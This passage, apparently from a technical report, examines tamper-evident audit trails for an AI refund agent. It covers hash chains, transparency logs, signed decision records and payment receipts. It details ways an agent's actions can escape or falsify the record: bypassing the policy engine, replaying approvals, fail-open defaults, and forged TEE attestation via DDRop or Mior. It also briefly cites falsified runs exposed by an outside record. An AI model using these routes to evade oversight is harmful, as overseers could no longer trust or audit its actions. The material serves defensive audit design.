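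| Transparency log | Which log, its public key and its witnesses | It can split its history if it has no witnesses |
| Public blockchain | Which contract and account belong to the shop | Fees, and delays when the network is busy |

In a similar comparison, Bindschaedler and colleagues list no advance agreement for the blockchain, because nobody has to choose a trusted intermediary. This slightly understates what is needed. By their own account, a verifier has to know which blockchain contract and which account are authoritative, for example from a signed notice that the operator publishes. If the shop publishes two conflicting roots for the same batch from one account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But if nobody has fixed the account, the shop can publish two histories from two accounts and later produce whichever one it prefers. The parties also need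 to arrange how to obtain the records themselves, since the blockchain holds only hashes.

The shop and the payments company already have a contract, so the easiest solution is probably for that contract to name a transparency log and its witnesses.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured a system that combines most of these parts. Their Agent Flight Recorder writes one record for each action, with fields for what the agent proposed, what the policy check returned, who approved it, what ran and what changed, among others. It chains the records, collects them into batches of 100, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then links the batches:

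Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and the first batch uses a string of zeros in place of an earlier result. The recorder publishes each Rₜ on a blockchain. If someone deletes batch 7, the deletion shows because nobody can recompute the published R₈ without R₇.

The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. This overhead is small compared with that of a tool call that uses a network. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a "layer 2" network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These prices combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees and exchange rates.

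To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Split the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

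The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its hash. There were no false alarms. The high scores in the first two columns seem to depend on the attacker altering an event without recomputing the other hashes.

The evaluation used synthetic events, except for a speed test on 38 real events from a coding agent. It didn't compare the system with a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so the results don't show that a blockchain works better than either.

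### How many recent records stay open

An intruder who arrives just before a checkpoint can rewrite everything since the last one. If the engine makes r decisions a second, sends a checkpoint every T seconds, and the checkpoint takes d seconds to reach its outside holder, the number of open records is at most

r × (T + d)

With d close to zero, and with Bindschaedler and colleagues' layer 2 price of about 0.23 cents per checkpoint, the figures are:

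| Interval | Open records at 1 decision a second | Open records at 50 a second | Blockchain fees per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 500 | $20 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 3,000 | $3.30 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 30,000 | $0.33 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 180,000 | $0.06 |

The fees depend on the number of checkpoints, not the number of records, so a busy shop has little reason to wait an hour. If a quiet shop with 20 refunds a day closes a batch only after 100 records, a record could wait five days for its checkpoint. A better rule is to close a batch after 100 records or one minute, whichever comes first.

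For large refunds, the payments service could wait to pay until a checkpoint covers the decision, so that nobody can change the record undetected after the payment. An operator can deliberately delay checkpoints to leave itself time to change records, so somebody outside the shop should watch for late ones.

If the engine replaces its signing key after each entry and erases the old one, an outside intruder could delete the open records in the gap but not rewrite them, because the keys that signed them would no longer exist.

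### Standards for receipts and agent logs

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force published two relevant standards from its work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), which began with records about software but can handle any signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a transparency service, to which the shop would submit each signed decision record. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the record to an append-only log, and returns a receipt proving that the log contains the record. (The receipts from a payments service instead describe what that service received.) If a record is too sensitive to share, the shop can submit a hash of it.

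The companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), defines the receipt's format and uses the inclusion and consistency proofs from Certificate Transparency. To check that a record is in the log, the verifier computes the root from the record and the proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. Both steps work offline. The standard recommends leaving the root out of the receipt so that software can't verify the signature without also checking the proof.

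An issuer can still submit some records and withhold others. The common interface for submitting records is also less settled. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) was on its tenth revision in May.

The formats designed specifically for agents are only drafts by individuals:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a hash chain with optional signatures by the agent's own key. The agent's operator could recompute such a chain unless it also sent checkpoints elsewhere. The March version had an expiry date of 29 September 2026.
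- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define signed records of whole conversations, including tool calls, which an operator can submit to a SCITT service. They also recommend write-once storage for archives. The February version had an expiry date of 29 August 2026.
- Mih's draft, from August, has the operator keep its own log and send checkpoints to witnesses, one of which can be a SCITT service. It expires in March 2027.

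Mih's arrangement would suit the shop best, since the records stay in-house and only small checkpoints leave. The shop could use the two finished standards for the receipts, but it may have to change the record format later.

### Records kept for years

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele list minimum retention periods of six months under the EU AI Act and twelve months under the payment card industry's security standard. Disputes can last longer than these periods, and a signing key may not stay secret for as long as the records matter.

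Someone who steals the engine's signing key in March 2028 can backdate forgeries to 2026, which casts doubt on genuine records too. A dishonest shop could leak its own key so that it can call an embarrassing approval a forgery.

As with a recent theft, the time a record entered an outside log settles most of these cases. The record of the kettle refund can still be trusted if it entered the log in November 2026. When nobody knows exactly when the key was stolen, the cut-off has to be the last day on which the key was certainly safe. The entry time shows only that a record existed by then, and the SCITT architecture warns that records may enter a log in a different order from the order in which their issuers signed them.

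If the engine erases an attested key after an hour, the danger is reduced, because an attacker in 2028 can obtain the key only if someone copied it during that hour.

The outside log's key can be stolen as well. If it is, the SCITT architecture lets the service roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. Records that arrived after that point lose their proof of time. The shop can guard against this by registering each record with two independent services, which the standard allows. It can also attach a timestamp from a separate authority. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) standardised the format for this in February.

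Long storage also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. Flight Recorder encrypts the details of each event and stores them apart from the hashes, so an operator can destroy a key to make the details unreadable without breaking the log's proofs. The operator has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone with that key can compute the key for each record. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining hashes and labels disclose.

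## Showing that no action escaped the record

Checkpoints and witnesses protect only records that somebody has written, so they wouldn't reveal a 1,900-euro refund on order 7732 if it bypassed the engine. They provide evidence of *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed the recorded entries. Showing *completeness*, which means that the record contains everything that happened, requires different evidence.

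A log can become incomplete without anyone cheating. Shaw ran Oathpost's engine with a database setting that confirms a write before the data reaches the disk, then killed the database. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that callers had already received. They were the newest entries, and all five chains still verified. Shaw found the losses because the test client had kept its own list of the answers it received.

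### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that better signatures or chains can't solve this. The proof compares two possible histories, or worlds. Take the claim that the engine approved every refund the agent issued on 12 November:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | 40, 180 and 95 euros | 40, 180, 95 and 1,900 euros |
| Entries in the shop's log | 40, 180 and 95 euros | 40, 180 and 95 euros |
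| Signatures, hash chain and checkpoints | Valid | Valid |
| The claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the shop's log sees the same bytes in both worlds, so any fixed rule for judging the log gives the same verdict in both. "True" would be wrong in the second world and "false" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong has to leave the question undecided. Outside checkpoints don't change this, because they cover the three entries the shop submitted, which are identical in both worlds.

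The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The audited party, here the shop and its agent, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen.
- Independent writers, such as the payments company, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- The auditor's rule is *sound*, meaning that it never calls a false claim true or a true claim false.
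- A further forbidden refund could happen without changing any independent record that the rule reads.

The first assumption favors the shop, since compromised software can also invent entries. Without it, the log still wouldn't prove that every action was recorded, because a dishonest shop would have even more ways to produce the same file.

An operator can make the last assumption false by ensuring that no refund can happen without a decision, or that every refund leaves a trace with somebody else. An attested engine that numbers its decisions does neither. If the numbers run 1186, 1187, 1189, the auditor knows that a decision is missing, but the refund on order 7732 never reached the engine, so it left no gap.

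Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. A single refund in the payments ledger that the agent issued without the engine's approval makes the claim false, however many other records are missing. To be sure the engine didn't approve the refund, the auditor needs a complete log of its decisions for the relevant period, since the shop might have lost the part that contains the approval. The engine's counter helps the auditor check for gaps, because an unbroken run of numbers up to an outside checkpoint shows that no decision in that run is missing.

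The auditor also has to know who made the extra refund. In Zhao's invented email case, the firm's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Zhao doesn't count the fourth as a violation, because a person may have sent it from the same account. The shop can avoid this doubt by giving the agent a refund credential that no employee uses and having the payments company record which credential made each refund.

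### Who holds the payment credential

The simplest way to make refunds go through the engine is to give the payment credential only to the enforcement point. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) places the enforcement point in a gateway between the agents and the services they call. An agent can generate any request, but only requests the gateway admits reach the service.

In the shop, this would stop the agent's direct refund on order 7732. It wouldn't stop the compromised sidecar from turning 180 euros into 1,800, because the sidecar holds the credential. Muruaga assumes attackers can't compromise the gateway, so this attack is outside the design's scope.

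*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys how agents that move digital money get access to signing keys, and finds a general move away from keeping keys in the agent's own program. One option is to put the key in protected hardware so that nobody can copy it. The hardware would also have to check the engine's decision before signing, because otherwise the sidecar could get a signature on anything it sends without needing a copy of the key.

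Another option, *threshold custody*, splits the key into shares so that no single component can sign alone. The toy RSA key from earlier, with the public pair 33 and 3 and the private key 7, shows how this can work. Suppose the sidecar holds the share 3 and the engine holds the share 4, which add up to 7. The request for 180 euros hashes to 5, and each component raises 5 to the power of its share and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

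- The sidecar computes 5³ = 125, which leaves 26.
- The engine computes 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 31.
- Multiplying the two gives 26 × 31 = 806, which leaves 14.

The whole key would give the same signature, 14. If the sidecar changes the request to 1,800 euros, the hash becomes 9. The sidecar can compute its own part, 3, but it also needs the engine's part, 27, and the engine has allowed only the 180-euro request. With keys of realistic size, the sidecar cannot practically guess the missing part.

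For this to work, the engine must compute the request's hash itself. If it signed any hash that the sidecar supplied, the sidecar could supply the 9. The payments service also has to accept signed requests. Many services instead accept a password or a fixed token, which anyone who holds it can use.

### Decisions that travel with the request

The outside service can make the comparison itself if the signed decision arrives with the request. Algithami proposes a format for this, the Policy Decision Record, in which the policy engine approves one exact transaction. The proposal concerns blockchain transactions, where a separate signer holds the key to the money. For a refund, the payments service could play the signer's part:

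| Field | Value for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's policy engine |
| Subject | The shop's account with the payments company |
| Audience | The payments service |
| Issue and expiry times | 09:30:04 and 09:31:04 |
| Intent hash | The hash of "refund 180 euros on order 7731" in its fixed form |
| Decision | Approve |
| Extra limits (optional) | None |

Before it moves any money, the signer makes five checks:

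1. The signature belongs to a policy engine that it trusts.
2. The audience field names this signer, so nobody has taken the record from another service.
3. The record hasn't expired.
4. The hash of the request it received matches the intent hash.
5. The request stays within any extra limits that the engine added.

The altered refund fails the fourth check. In this attack, which Algithami calls "PDR swapping", an agent gets approval for a harmless request and then substitutes another. If the signer ran on the shop's own server, an intruder who controlled both the sidecar and the signer could skip the check.

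The sidecar could still take the same sum by sending the approved refund of 180 euros ten times within the minute, because every copy would pass these five checks. The proposal includes a nonce in the request to prevent replays, but the checks don't cover whether it has already been used. The payments service therefore has to remember each decision number until the record expires. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for approving individual transactions, explicitly requires that a one-time credential be unused before a payment can go through. The credential is tied to the exact transaction, the audience and an expiry time, among other things.

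| Arrangement | Sidecar sends 1,800 euros instead of 180 | Sidecar sends the approved 180 euros ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sidecar holds the credential | Goes through | Goes through |
| The sidecar and engine each hold a share of the key | Stopped | Goes through |
| The service asks for a signed decision but doesn't compare hashes | Goes through | Goes through |
| The service compares hashes | Stopped | Goes through |
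| The service compares hashes and accepts each decision once | Stopped | Only the first goes through |

For limits on totals, *Provable Compliance* also requires the system to reserve each amount in one indivisible step before payment. Suppose the shop caps the agent's refunds at 1,000 euros a day, and the agent has used 850 when two requests for 150 euros each arrive together. If the engine checks both against the 850, it allows both, and the day's total reaches 1,150. Reserving 150 euros for the first request would leave nothing for the second.

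The decision must also be about the payment itself, but some systems approve an agent just once, when it logs in. A companion protocol, *Provable Authority* (2026), separates the decision to open a session from the decision on a transaction, and the session decision can't authorise a payment.

Algithami's proposed fields don't identify the policy version. If an administrator raised the limit in R-4 to 2,000 euros, the engine would issue a valid approval for 1,800 euros, and the payments service couldn't detect that the limit had changed. Including the policy hash would solve this if the service had the expected hash to compare it with. The service also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to the attested engine. Otherwise the shop could register its own key and approve any payment. The format is still a proposal, and Algithami lists a working reference version among the first milestones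 not yet reached.

If a dishonest shop signs a false approval, the payments company now has a copy. The shop can't easily deny having signed it, even if it deletes the decision from its own log.

### Storing the evidence before the action

A refund with a valid decision could still go unrecorded if the shop's log fails before the entry is written. Under Muruaga's rule, the gateway stores the evidence before the action runs, and denies the action if it can't reach the evidence storage. Each entry contains the action, its parameters, the agent's identity and permissions, the policy version, the decision and a hash link to the previous entry.

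Muruaga concludes that every executed action has evidence. This follows only if the gateway is honest and every action passes through it. The evidence also has to stay in the store, so Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash.

Muruaga has the engine check that the store is reachable, and also says that the gateway writes the evidence before the action. That order matters because a reachability check alone isn't enough. In one of Shaw's tests, the database kept running but had no room for new records, so every write failed. Oathpost refused the requests because it has to finish writing the record before it answers. A system that only checked the connection could have let them through unrecorded.

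With the database set to write to disk before confirming, Shaw found no decision that had reached a caller but was missing from the chain. Each of the 13 kinds of fault ran only five times, so rare losses remain possible. Writing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load. On the test laptop, one customer's log could sustain about 58 decisions a second with 99 per cent of answers arriving within half a second. Adding a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between the engine and its database reduced that rate to about one decision a second. A shop with 20 refunds a day would hardly notice the slowdown, but a busy one would do better with the engine and the database close together.

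### Other routes to the money

All of this fails if someone can issue a refund without going through the engine. An employee may have a login to the payments company's website and issue refunds there. An old script may contain a second credential that nobody cancelled, or the finance department may refund customers by bank transfer. In each case, the engine's records accurately list every decision it made but omit the refund.

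Even if the shop keeps the credential in the sidecar, it must still show that no other credential exists, which it can't prove from its own files. The payments company could give the regulator a list of every login and key that could issue refunds from the shop's account during the period. It could also refuse any refund from that account without a signed decision, whichever screen or key the request came from. This is much stronger, because a key the shop had forgotten still couldn't issue a refund without a signed decision. Refunds by bank transfer would bypass this check, so the shop should limit its claim to refunds made through this account.

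Operators sometimes deliberately let calls bypass the engine so that work can continue when it is down. Oathpost's client library allows this by default. If no answer arrives, the library lets the call run and writes a marker in a local file. In Shaw's tests, 103 calls ran this way, with no decision on record, while the database or the engine was down. With the library's strict setting, no call ran without a recorded approval. An attacker who can crash the engine could use the default setting to get calls through without a decision, and the only evidence would be the marker in a file on the operator's side.

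Shaw assumes that every call goes through the engine and refers to another project, guardscope, to measure whether this is true. Guardscope compares what agents did, as recorded by the operating system's kernel, with what the control checked. This comparison can find a bypass on the agent's machine, but probably not a refund that somebody makes from a browser elsewhere.

### Receipts from the service that acted

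If the shop can't close every route, the auditor needs a *second writer*, a party outside the shop's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao recommends that standards require operators to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Each record has to be checked against the other, as in the Hearsay experiment, where an outside record exposed all 28 falsified runs.

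The payments company already has its ledger, but an auditor often receives it as a file that the shop has downloaded and could have edited. Figuera's protocol, called Sello, has the service sign each entry. For the kettle refund it would work like this:

1. The agent's owner creates a key pair for encryption. The issuer of the agent's access token puts the public key in the token and signs the token.
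2. The agent sends the refund request with the token, and the payments service checks the issuer's signature.
3. The service makes the refund or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt with an agent identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
5. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's public key.
6. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
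7. It sends the result to a transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.

The public key has to be inside the signed token because a compromised agent could otherwise supply a different key and make the receipts unreadable to the owner.

To collect the receipts, the owner hashes the token and asks each trusted log for entries labelled with that hash. For each entry, the owner checks that it came from the right log, verifies the proof of inclusion, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

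The complete signed envelope is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, because the receipt contains only hashes. Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds of computing time. These times come from a laptop with a simulated log in the same program, so they don't include network time.

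Sello wouldn't prevent the altered refund, but the mismatched hash in the receipt would expose it. An auditor who knew the other details could recover the true amount by trying every possible value.

Figuera has in mind an owner who distrusts the company that runs the agent. The shop both owns and runs its agent, so only the shop could decrypt the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key as well, but hasn't built this. Even without it, a regulator who knows the token's hash can count the receipts, because the label and the signing service's key number aren't encrypted. The shop would then have to account for each one. If the shop had a second token that the regulator didn't know about, the count would miss refunds made with it, so the regulator should get the list of tokens from whoever issues them.

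### What the receipts miss

If an employee makes a refund on the payments company's website without the agent's token, the ordinary ledger would include it but the receipts would not, so receipts can't fully replace the ledger. For agents that act without calling any participating service, Figuera suggests that certain services send signed "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, so that a missing one would look suspicious. But an operator could block the heartbeats too, and a missing heartbeat wouldn't show what the agent had done.

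Records from several services make collusion between a service and the operator harder to hide. If a real refund also causes an email provider to notify the customer and a warehouse to cancel a delivery, a receipt from the payments company looks odd without matching records from the other two. Such a mismatch is circumstantial evidence, and comparing records doesn't help with actions that involve only one service.

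Receipts can also go missing by accident. To avoid delaying the agent, Figuera recommends that a service answer first and send the receipt to the log in the background. A crash between the two steps could lose the receipt for a refund that had already gone out, much as Shaw's database lost decisions. A payments company that wanted a complete set of receipts would have to store each one durably before answering and accept the delay.

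Services haven't adopted Sello, and Figuera admits that they have no reason to. A law could require it, or payment networks could refuse to settle transactions that don't use it. Customers might also pay more for services that use it. A common standard would help. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes to the Internet Engineering Task Force that each party to an agent's action generate audit records. This proposal is also only a draft.

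### Getting every receipt out of the log

Even when a service has published every receipt, the log may return only some of them, and inclusion proofs won't show that any are missing. This can happen by accident, because Sigstore's public log, which Sello uses for now, doesn't index the label that Sello searches for. A search may therefore need an extra index, which may be incomplete. Figuera describes three ways to get complete results.

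With signed answers, the log's operator signs a statement that a list contains every entry with a given label, up to a given size of the log. If another such entry turns up later, the owner can prove that the statement was false. Until then, the owner has to trust the operator.

A log can do better by keeping a second Merkle tree with its entries sorted by label. Suppose the labels in order are 14, 31, 31, 31 and 58. To show that label 31 has exactly three receipts, the log proves that these five entries are adjacent in the tree. A fourth receipt with label 31 would have to lie between 14 and 58, but only three entries do. Someone still has to check that the sorted tree contains every entry in the main log.

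The owner can download the whole log, rebuild the Merkle tree and compare its root with a checkpoint that witnesses have signed. If the operator has left out any entry, the roots don't match. The owner can then search the entries by label and decrypt only their own. For ten million Sello envelopes, the download would be about 4.7 gigabytes, which is practical for an annual audit but awkward for a daily check.

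The service can send each receipt to several logs, and the owner searches all of them. One honestly run log is enough to reveal a receipt that the operators of the others withhold. Using several logs multiplies the work of publishing, and it doesn't help if one company runs them all.

None of these methods can recover a receipt that the service never published. The payments company could number each account's receipts, using the space that Sello leaves for a service's own fields, so that a jump from 19 to 21 would reveal a missing receipt. Numbering alone would not reveal that the last receipts of the month were missing, so the company could also sign a month-end statement of how many refunds it made and their total value.

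### What each remedy needs from outsiders

| Remedy | What the payments company must do | Who else must cooperate | What happens to the 1,800-euro refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sidecar holds the credential | List every login and key that can issue refunds | Nobody | It goes through, and the shop's log hides it |
| The sidecar and engine share the key | Accept signed requests and close other routes | Nobody | It fails |
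| The service requires a matching decision | Check the signature, hash and number for every refund | Someone who can vouch for the engine's key | It fails |
| The auditor receives the ledger directly | Send an export to the auditor | Nobody | It goes through, and the comparison exposes it |
| The service issues Sello receipts | Sign, encrypt and publish a receipt for each refund | The token issuer, the key registry, and the log and its witnesses | It goes through, and the comparison exposes it |

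The ledger export requires the least from the payments company, which already keeps the data, and it includes refunds that employees make by hand. Combined with a credential that only the attested machine holds, it is the best choice for most shops today. The auditor must trust the payments company to export everything, but every arrangement here requires some trust in that company.

Of these remedies, only checking decisions before payment both blocks the altered refund and lets the payments company close every route through the account. It requires new software at the company, and a fault in the shop's engine would stop all refunds. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for large refunds, so a payments company could start by requiring a signed decision above 200 euros, where R-4 already makes the customer wait for an approver. The 1,800-euro refund would then fail, and smaller ones would rely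 on the comparison with the ledger.

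## Judging how far the attestation can be trusted

A payments company that accepts only decisions signed by the attested engine must trust the report that authenticates the engine's key. In 2026, research teams forged such reports on both Intel's and AMD's processors, and another team read secrets from a protected machine without altering its report. All these attacks require control of the host computer, and some also require physical access to it. A report's trustworthiness therefore depends heavily on who owns the machine and who can physically reach it.

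### What a valid report takes for granted

| What the reader trusts | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's keys | Nobody can sign a report with them outside the genuine hardware |
| The processor's firmware | It measures what really loaded and reports it unchanged |
| Whoever houses the machine, often a cloud provider | Nobody tampers with the hardware |
| The verifier | It makes every check |
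| The measured code | It has no flaw that lets an attacker take it over |

The last two can fail without any attack on the hardware. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an Internet-Draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), lists three critical advisories from August 2026. Two concern Cocos AI, a system for running AI in protected machines. In one, the software could tie an Intel report to the wrong connection. In the other, it could accept an AMD report whose caller-supplied data was empty or missing. That field normally holds the nonce and the hash of the engine's key, so a report without it could accompany any key. In the third advisory, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies generated for Contrast don't detect every substituted container image, so the hardware could correctly attest such a policy while the machine ran the wrong container.

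The reader also relies on random numbers. Sardar and colleagues mention a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that weren't random enough while still signaling success. If an engine made its signing key from such numbers, someone might be able to guess the key, but the hardware would still sign a report containing the key's hash.

### Attacks that start in the machine room

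In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that records traffic on current DDR5 memory using an *interposer*, a small circuit board inserted between a computer's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker can use the recordings to extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and can also obtain attestation keys. Anyone with an attestation key can use any computer to sign a report containing whatever measurements they choose.

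Other interposers change what the processor reads. Battering RAM costs about $50 and works on older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). It behaves normally during startup, so the machine passes its checks, and later corrupts or replays protected memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to DDR5. It uses a board that costs $159 in parts, which an attacker who already controls the host's software can install in one brief visit. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old value. The encryption on these processors hides data but doesn't show whether it is current, so the old value still decrypts correctly.

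On Intel TDX, the team used this to forge a report. They started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one, and got a validly signed report. In the shop's case, an attacker could run an engine with a 2,000-euro limit whose report shows the measurements of the approved engine with R-4. The forgery works even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode. In the default mode, the team also switched somebody else's protected machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored the machine so that the victim saw no change. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of setting the debug switch, so the chance of ten attempts all failing is less than one in a thousand.

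The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The AMD results are less severe because the team reports interfering with protected machines but not forging an attestation report.

AMD's general position is that SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. In its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave that reason for not fixing TEE.fail. It had taken the same position on a different memory attack a month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). But for another attack that requires physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware updates as an extra precaution. Intel also published an advisory on TEE.fail.

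De Meulemeester and colleagues object that chip makers and cloud companies offer this technology as protection even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machine. They also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. Both positions are consistent with the published documents. AMD stated the limit in advance, but a customer who reads only that the hardware keeps the provider out would not guess that the provider can get around that protection with a $159 board.

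### Attacks through the host's own software

A *hypervisor* is the program that runs virtual machines on a host. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine from a hostile hypervisor, and to do so it keeps a table of who owns each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table at startup.

Mior, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with that step so that part of the table stays unprotected. According to *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The researchers call the attack software-only, although it needs a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, under the attacker's control. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that the attacker must control the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The memory attack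 worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and the security processor signed that measurement. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

This attack is within the scope of AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, which treats the BIOS as untrusted. AMD lists firmware against Mior, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers a further platform update in December.

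Two earlier attacks corrupted the same table. *RMPocalypse* (2025) forged attestation values after a single eight-byte overwrite. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged reports by misdirecting data inside the chip. The Mior team says its flaw is unrelated to FABRICKED and to the fix for it. Since three such attacks have appeared in little more than a year, there may well be a fourth.

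Skyfall, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads the protected machine's secrets without altering the attestation report. *SKYFALL* explains that a processor can leave sensitive values in a small internal memory, where privileged software can recover them through an indirect leak. The team recovered a virtual machine's saved registers (the processor's working storage) and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they point to a known technique that would let a real attacker advance the machine step by step to that moment. An engine's signing key must pass through the processor every time the engine signs, so it's probably exposed in the same way.

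| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it gives the attacker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access | Secret keys, including attestation keys | AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software and one brief visit | Forged reports on Intel TDX | The team told Intel and AMD before publishing |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a suitable device | Forged reports on AMD SEV-SNP, and access to memory | Firmware dated August 2026, with a platform update planned for December |
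| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Saved registers and keys on AMD SEV-SNP | Microcode dated August 2026, with a platform update planned for November |

### What the refund record would look like

Suppose the shop wants to pay a friend 900 euros and make it look like an approved refund. With DDRop or Mior, the shop could run a modified engine whose report shows the approved measurements. The engine creates a signing key, the hardware attests to the key, and the engine signs an "allow" for 900 euros naming an invented approver.

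This forgery is much harder to find than the sidecar's. The payments ledger and the decision record both show 900 euros. R-4 permits 900 euros when there's a named approver, so rerunning the policy also gives "allow". The only false statement is that a manager agreed. An auditor could expose it with records from an approvals server that the shop doesn't control, or by asking the manager.

The other attacks leave different traces:

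| What the attacker has | A forgery it allows | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the real engine's memory | An "allow" for 900 euros with no approver, marked as a decision under R-4 | Running R-4 again, unless the attacker also falsified the request |
| The engine's signing key | A decision that the engine never made | Two records with the same counter value, if the engine's own series is complete |
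| The processor's attestation key | A report for an engine that never ran | A processor that isn't on an independent list of the shop's machines, if the attacker used a key from elsewhere |

An auditor would learn very little from examining the attestation report, because its signature, nonce and measurements can all be correct in each of these cases. Inspecting the server can't rule out an attack either, since someone can install an interposer in a few minutes and may have removed it before the inspection. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an observant operator could notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

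### A genuine report from a different machine

*Relay attacks* don't require a forged report. They matter when the enforcement point uses the network to check an engine on another machine.

Such connections normally use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to the connection, often during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. In a relay attack, the sidecar receives a genuine report from the approved engine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. The related *diversion attack* redirects the sidecar to a different server. Both attacks work because a report identifies software better than it identifies the other end of a connection.

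The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* describes a relay attack on Cocos AI. The attacker first has to extract a temporary TLS key from the protected machine. In the affected versions, the attestation report was tied to that key but not to the particular connection, so the attacker could use the key to pose as the engine.

Toy numbers show what was missing. In the key exchange that TLS uses, each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. The sidecar picks 6 and sends 8, and the engine picks 15 and sends 19. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder. Both get 2, which becomes their shared secret. (With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper can't work it out.)

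Now an attacker sits between them, picks 13, and sends 21 to both. The stolen key lets the attacker sign this exchange as if it were the engine. The result is two connections with different secrets:

| Connection | Shared secret |
|---|---|
| Sidecar to attacker | 18 |
| Attacker to engine | 7 |

A report that contains only the sidecar's nonce and the engine's public key looks valid on both connections, because the attacker can relay the nonce. If the report also contained a hash derived from the engine's shared secret, the sidecar would compare it with a hash derived from its own. The hashes would differ, because the engine's secret is 7 and the sidecar's is 18, and the sidecar would close the connection.

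Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying a report to a TLS handshake. All seven failed, including those that used nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and several combinations. The draft recommends attesting after the handshake, when both sides have the final keys. It argues that this also saves work, because long-lived connections need repeated attestation anyway.

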